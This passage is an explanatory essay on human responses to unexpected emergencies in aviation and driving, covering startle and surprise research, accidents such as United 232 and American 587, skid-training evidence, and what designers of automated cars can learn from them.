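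Some procedures include a deliberate wait. When an engine fails just after takeoff, many airlines teach crews to do nothing but fly the aircraft until it reaches at least 400 feet, then identify the failed engine and shut it down. In February 2015, the captain of a TransAsia ATR 72 near Taipei shut down the working engine after the other had lost power, and 43 people died. Waiting to shut down a failed engine does little harm because a twin-engine airliner can climb on the other one. By contrast, the one-second pause in Uber's test car in Tempe used up most of the time left before impact.

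Procedures cover only the emergencies their writers foresaw. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022), in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, argue that advanced aircraft can now get into too many states for checklists to cover them all. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* describes a Hawker business jet that hit a glider. The crew didn't know that a large part of the right wing was missing, that an engine had stopped or that a damaged tank was losing fuel, but they landed safely.

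In *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures*, Cruit, Kochan and colleagues (2022) asked 50 airline pilots what they do when no procedure fits. The pilots said they adapt a procedure they know and draw on past experience and their knowledge of the aircraft's systems. These are self-reports, and most of the pilots also said they handle unexpected events well.

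### Recovering from an upset

An upset is an unintended and dangerous flight condition, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees or a speed too low for the aircraft's attitude. Many upsets involve a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down, even if the aircraft is already falling.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) teaches pilots a fixed sequence for recovering from a stall. The pilot disconnects the autopilot and automatic throttle, lowers the nose until the stall warnings stop, levels the wings, adds thrust as needed, retracts the speed brakes and returns to the planned path.

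In February 2009, a stall warning activated on Colgan Air Flight 3407 near Buffalo, New York. The captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward, and he overrode a device that was pushing the nose down. Fifty people died. At the time, pilots mostly practised the approach to a stall, and examiners often graded them on how little altitude they lost. That grading rewarded adding power and holding the nose up, which can make a full stall worse. Altitude loss was a badly chosen score, like the looser one in the J-turn study.

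The FAA later told examiners to stop using a fixed limit on altitude loss. Since March 2019, US airlines have also had to train their pilots in full stalls and upset recovery.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what a person expects and what happens, and it can build slowly. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023), startle can disrupt simple movements for 3 seconds, complex ones for up to 10 seconds, and information processing for 30 to 60 seconds.

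The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) summarises an experiment by Steve Casner of NASA and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested how 18 working Boeing 747 pilots handled a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on takeoff in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly when an emergency happened the way it did in training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergency happened in an unfamiliar way.

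These pilots knew the right responses but had little practice recognising when to use them. But Casner and colleagues did not measure how surprised the pilots were, so their experiment can't separate the effect of surprise from the effects of the other differences between the two versions.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, controlled this more carefully. Twenty airline pilots practised the FAA's stall recovery in a simulator, then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once by surprise. Before the surprise stall, the researchers told them the stall exercises were over and the next part was about sensory illusions. A strong tailwind then caused the stall while the pilots were looking away to rate how sick they felt. Half the pilots had the surprise stall first.

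| Step in the recovery | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Turned off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down long enough and avoided a late or second stall warning | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

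When surprised, 14 of the 20 pilots completed fewer steps, and none completed more. Their average response time rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds, partly because they were looking away. All 20 recovered safely, and they lost an average of only 186 feet more altitude when surprised. The pilots had only a short practice session, so the experiment doesn't show how surprise affects someone with thorough training.

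In 2018, most of the same researchers tested whether varied practice helps. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour in a simulated light twin-engine aircraft that was unfamiliar to most of them. Each flew 14 practice runs with uneven thrust or a faulty rudder. Ten pilots knew what would fail and repeated nearly identical runs. The other ten met the failures in mixed order, with different timing, sides and winds, and had to identify each problem themselves the first time.

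All 20 pilots then faced a new combination of failures, in which the right engine gradually lost power during takeoff and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. If the two kinds of practice were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large only about 0.5% of the time. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three in that group responded to a loss of roll control by adding power, which made the uneven thrust worse.

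The varied group did not become better at handling surprises in general. In a separate test, the airspeed indicator began to read too low, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they noticed. Varied practice seems to have taught the pilots how thrust, speed and control are related, which helped only when the new problem involved those relations. The test also came right after practice, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts.

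Startle itself measurably slows pilots' responses. Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, had 26 pilots fly eight simulated scenarios while listening to numbers and clicking a button once for odd and twice for even. For each extra point of startle on a five-point scale, the pilots answered 49 milliseconds more slowly. Surprise had no significant separate effect. A rise from the lowest to the highest startle rating would therefore add about 200 milliseconds, less than the 260 milliseconds that an engine failure added after the researchers had accounted for startle. Keeping control of the aircraft apparently slowed the pilots more than startle did. But the pilots knew they were in no danger, so startle in a real emergency is probably stronger.

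Reports from real flights are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Sharma and Ganuthula (2026), in *Human Factors Associated With Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, searched 38,655 US incident reports for words such as "startled", "froze" and "panic". Pilots lost control of the aircraft in 7.1% of the 2,642 reports that contained such words and in 3.0% of the others. Startle may have contributed to the loss of control or resulted from it. The reports are also voluntary, so they aren't a representative sample of incidents.

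Familiarity with the aircraft may also help, though the evidence is hard to interpret. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (Peng, Niu and colleagues, 2025) found that 27 trainees strayed about 14% further from their target speed, height and heading after an unexpected stall than after an instrument failure. A stall changes an aircraft's speed and height even if the pilot responds perfectly, so the difference doesn't reflect pilot error alone. The study found larger effects in a less familiar twin-engine simulator, but the emergency there was an engine failure, not a stall.

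In Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues' (2026) *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, crews in simulated airliners did better when they switched often between controlling the aircraft and planning ahead. In a study by Michael Gillen, reported by Flight Safety Foundation, crews trained to handle startle coped better with the period of impaired thinking that follows. Success in Gillen's high-altitude scenario depended most on identifying the problem correctly.

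### United 232

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart at 37,000 feet. Fragments cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, so the pilots could no longer move the rudder, elevators or ailerons. No procedure covered this, because the designers had considered the loss of all three systems practically impossible.

The crew steered with the two remaining engines. More thrust on one side turned the aircraft towards the other. More thrust on both raised the nose, because the engines hung below the wings. Dennis Fitch, an instructor on board as a passenger, worked the throttles while the crew handled everything else.

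Without its elevators, the aircraft kept climbing and diving in a slow cycle called a phugoid. For an aircraft at speed V, each cycle lasts roughly:

T = √2 · πV/g

At 215 knots (about 110 m/s), each cycle lasts 50 seconds. The crew flew like this for about 44 minutes, or several dozen cycles, so they had time to try a change in thrust, see its effect and correct the next one.

The aircraft reached the runway at Sioux City, Iowa, but was descending too fast, and one wing hit the ground first. Of the 296 people on board, 184 survived. Test pilots later tried the same approach in a simulator. The NTSB concluded that landing this way at a chosen place and speed was largely a matter of chance, and that airlines could not usefully train crews to do it.

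Engineers built a computer controller that steers a plane using only engine thrust. In August 1995, NASA used it to land an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, while the pilot chose the heading and descent angle. Steering this way is hard for a person because engines respond slowly, so the correction for a dive has to begin before the dive is obvious. A computer can do this consistently, and engineers can test it many times before anyone needs it.

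### US Airways 1549

The crew who landed on the Hudson River had about three and a half minutes after birds disabled both engines. Their checklist for a double engine failure was designed for cruising altitude, where they would have had much more time to restart the engines, and they completed only part of it. The airline had taught landing on water in the classroom but not in the simulator.

The crew used familiar techniques to carry out the unusual river landing. They lowered the nose to keep up speed, tried to restart the engines and slowed the descent just before touchdown, as in any landing. The captain also switched on the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, long before the checklist reached that step. The NTSB considered this critical because it kept the aircraft's normal flight controls working, including the stall protection described earlier.

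The NTSB also tested in a simulator whether the aircraft could have reached an airport. When pilots turned towards an airport as soon as the birds struck, they landed at LaGuardia in 7 of 13 attempts and at Teterboro in one of two. When a pilot waited 35 seconds before turning towards LaGuardia, to allow time to recognise the problem and decide what to do, the simulated aircraft crashed.

One delayed attempt can't establish a success rate. But even a 7 in 13 chance would have been poor with 155 people on board and a densely populated city below. The pilots in the simulator also knew what would happen and which airport to choose. A fair comparison has to limit them to what the real crew knew and include the time the crew needed to learn it.

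### American 587

On 12 November 2001, an American Airlines Airbus A300 flew into the wake of a Boeing 747 shortly after leaving New York's Kennedy airport. The first officer pushed the rudder pedals back and forth several times in less than seven seconds, and the tail fin broke off. The crash killed all 260 people on board and 5 on the ground. *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004) is the NTSB's report on the accident.

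The NTSB found that the wake did not endanger the aircraft's stability and that the first officer tended to overreact to wake encounters. In the decision rule, C was close to zero and M was enormous, so no probability of danger could have justified the maneuver.

His training encouraged it. According to the NTSB, the airline's ground school taught pilots to use the rudder to help control roll during upsets. A simulator exercise then exaggerated the effect of wake turbulence on a large aircraft. It briefly blocked the pilot's controls so that the aircraft would roll steeply, and a pilot could conclude that only large inputs work. This is the reverse of the simulator problem with the racing policies, because pilots learned in the simulator to use more control than a real aircraft needs.

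The rudder was also easy to overuse. As the aircraft speeds up, a limiter reduces how far the rudder can turn, from 30 degrees at 165 knots or less to 9.3 degrees at 250 knots, according to the NTSB. On the A300-600, it does this by reducing how far the pedals can move. At low speed, full rudder takes about 4 inches of pedal travel and 65 pounds of force. At 250 knots, close to the aircraft's speed in the accident, it takes about 1.2 inches and 32 pounds.

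The limiter restricted the size of each pedal input but not the sequence, so it did not prevent the accident. Pressing one pedal swings the nose to the side, so the air strikes the fin at an angle. If the pilot reverses the pedals while the nose is still out to that side, the force from the rudder adds to the force from the sideways airflow. Each reversal timed this way makes the next swing larger. The load on the fin reached about twice the highest load engineers expected in service, and they had designed the fin to withstand only one and a half times that load.

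The design standard required aircraft to withstand a single full control input below a certain speed, called the design maneuvering speed, but it didn't cover a series of reversals. Pilots widely believed that no control input could break an aircraft below that speed, according to Flying's *AA587*. Since 2023, US rules have required new airliner designs to withstand a full rudder input followed by a full reversal.

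The NTSB named the first officer's unnecessary and excessive inputs as the probable cause, and the rudder design and the training programme as contributing factors. General advice can still mislead pilots. OGHFA's *Unexpected Events Training*, a briefing note for aviation instructors, recommends using the maximum available control inputs and power "if necessary". Doing so may save an aircraft that is rolling upside down, but a pilot also needs to know which controls can be used at their maximum without damaging the aircraft, and for how long.

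### Permission to break the rules

US aviation law gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the operating rules "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The FAA can then ask for a written explanation. A similar rule covers airline crews.

A pilot's permission to break rules in an emergency lasts only as long as the emergency and covers only what it requires. A pilot with a failing engine may land without clearance, for example, but may not ignore unrelated rules. The permission generally does not protect a pilot whose carelessness caused the emergency.

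Automated cars have no such general permission. UN Regulation 157, as adopted, did not let a car cross a lane marking while steering around a danger, even if the next lane was empty. A designer could copy the pilots' rule by letting the car cross the marking only when braking can't prevent a serious crash and the next lane is clear. This would remove a legal obstacle, but the swerve would still need testing.

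### Brake first

Driving instructors and road-safety agencies usually tell drivers to brake hard in their lane and to swerve only if they are sure there is room. The common advice in the United States for deer is to brake and, if necessary, hit the animal. Some Canadian safety campaigns make an exception for moose, because a car often knocks a moose's legs away and its heavy body comes through the windscreen. In the decision rule, a moose raises C, the loss from staying in the lane.

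The usual advice to brake rather than steer makes sense for an ordinary driver, even on a fast road. The point-mass formulas favour steering above about 57 km/h, but they assume a driver who steers at the limit of grip, straightens out in time and knows that the next lane is free. M is high for an ordinary driver, who has probably never done this. Braking is one simple action, and with antilock brakes it no longer needs most of the skill it once did.

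Practice at turning the wheel also doesn't tell a driver where another car is going, which was the main difficulty in the Leeds simulator.

### Skid training

If drivers swerve badly because they lack practice, training should help. The Nordic countries tried such training on a large scale because new drivers there can easily skid on winter roads.

Norway introduced a compulsory second stage of driver training in 1979, which included driving on slippery surfaces. Alf Glad of Norway's Institute of Transport Economics found in 1988 that it had not reduced crashes on slippery roads, and that young men had more of them after the training than before. Finland made skid training compulsory for new drivers in 1990. Ari Katila, Esko Keskinen and Mika Hatakka reported in 1996 that it had not reduced new drivers' crashes on slippery roads. Peter Christensen and Glad found no safety benefit from a compulsory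 Norwegian course for drivers of heavy vehicles.

The usual explanation is overconfidence. Suppose a driver gets into one dangerous skid a year and fails to control half of them. Training reduces the failure rate to 40%, but the driver now goes faster on ice and has 30% more skids. The expected number of failures rises from 0.50 to 0.52 a year, even though the driver is more skilful.

Skills also fade, and a half-day course may give drivers confidence without much skill. A driver who learns to control a skid on a wide track practises on a known surface, with no oncoming traffic and an instructor announcing what comes next. Casner's pilots had much better training and still had trouble when the emergency looked different from what they had practised.

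The evidence for overconfidence is less direct than the crash figures. Most of these studies compared drivers before and after a change in the law, so differences in weather or traffic could have affected the results. Trained drivers may also have driven more in winter, which would increase their crashes without making each kilometre more dangerous. Later Finnish research by Katila and colleagues found that skid training made new drivers more confident, but found no matching rise in crashes.

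### Training for insight

In 1996, the Swedish researcher Nils Petter Gregersen tested the confidence effect by randomly dividing 53 learner drivers into two groups. Both groups trained for about half an hour in braking and avoiding an obstacle on a slippery surface. One group learned to perform the maneuver as well as possible, while the other learned how unreliable their control was by trying it in conditions where it could easily fail.

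A week later, Gregersen asked the learners how well they expected to do and then tested them. The skill group rated their ability higher than the insight group did, but the two groups performed about equally well. The half-hour of skill training increased confidence more than ability. Gregersen did not track the learners' later driving on the road, so the experiment can't show whether insight training prevents crashes.

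Reviews since then give little support to skill training. Daniel Mayhew and Herb Simpson concluded in 2002 that training in advanced skills such as skid control may increase crashes among young men. Katharine Ker and colleagues combined randomized trials of education for drivers who already had a licence, and found that trained drivers had 0.98 times as many crashes as untrained ones (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.01). This rules out a large benefit from those programmes, but most were remedial courses for American drivers with bad records, so they provide little evidence about skid training. Vanessa Beanland and colleagues reviewed the field in 2013 and saw more promise in teaching drivers to notice hazards and understand their own limits, but they found too few good evaluations to be sure.

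Electronic stability control has a much better record. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that it cuts the risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash by about half. It works whether or not the driver knows how to handle a slide. Drivers rarely notice it in normal use, so it probably encourages faster driving less than a day on a skid pan does.

### Judging a choice made in a second

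Under the sudden-emergency doctrine in US negligence law, a person who faces an unexpected danger doesn't have to choose as wisely as someone with time to think. Courts ask whether a reasonably careful person might have done the same in that emergency. The doctrine doesn't apply if the person's own negligence created the danger.

In a 1941 New York case, *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation*, an armed robber jumped into a taxi and ordered the driver to go. The driver braked suddenly and leapt out, and the empty taxi rolled onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court held that the driver was not negligent. Some states have since stopped giving juries a separate instruction about emergencies. Colorado's Supreme Court abolished the instruction in 2013 because the ordinary standard of reasonable care already takes the circumstances into account.

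The reason for this leniency mostly disappears when software makes the choice. Although the car has less than a second to act, its designers had years to decide what it should do when a truck blocks the road. They could simulate the scene, consult other people and measure how often swerving fails, and a court can reasonably ask whether they did. But designers can't foresee every emergency, and it would be unfair to blame them for a bad result merely because the outcome is now known.

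Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving reasoned in 2017 that a driver who kills one person to save several others in an emergency acts unlawfully but may not be blameworthy. Courts make such judgments afterwards, based on the particular circumstances, and the commission held that it is hard to turn them into general rules for software in advance.

### What machines can learn from the training

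Varied practice should help cars as well as pilots. In the 2018 experiment, most of the pilots who had repeated nearly identical runs failed when two familiar problems occurred together. A car's training should therefore vary the road surface, the timing, the position of the obstacle and the side that is free, and include scenes in which the right action is to do nothing. Engineers should also reserve some combinations for testing. All 18 of Casner's pilots handled the familiar emergencies correctly, so a test that repeats the training scenes may not show how a car would handle unfamiliar ones.

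It also helps to have tested maneuvers that can be combined. The crew of Flight 1549 combined actions they had practised separately, and a car might similarly combine a tested braking maneuver with a tested swerve. But the first maneuver affects how the car responds to the second. A car that has just braked hard has its weight on the front wheels, and one that has just swerved may still be sliding. Inputs that are harmless one at a time can destroy an aircraft in sequence, as happened on American 587, so engineers have to test the transitions as well as the individual maneuvers.

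For the same reason, a limit on steering angle is not enough. A controller could keep every steering command within bounds and still turn the wheel back and forth in time with the car's swaying until the car spins or rolls over. A better limit would apply to the forces and sideslip angle predicted for the next second or two, given how the car is already moving. Stability control does part of this.

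Pilots can sometimes improvise because they have time. The crew of United 232 had 44 minutes to learn how their damaged aircraft responded. The six-legged robot needed about a minute to find a new way to walk. An agent could reasonably experiment with small changes in thrust when it has altitude and time to spare, but a car with 0.9 seconds left has time for only one attempt.

A computer has no reflex to freeze at a loud noise, so unlike a pilot or driver, it doesn't need to practice staying calm. It can still respond slowly or wrongly when events don't match its model, as Uber's software did in Tempe, which is closer to surprise than to startle. Engineers can fix such faults directly, and the fix reaches every car that receives the update.

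A driving policy doesn't become overconfident the way a person does either, but training can still lead it to drive faster once it can swerve. Designers can avoid this by adding the emergency swerve without changing the policy's speed or following distance, which driving instructors can't do with their students.
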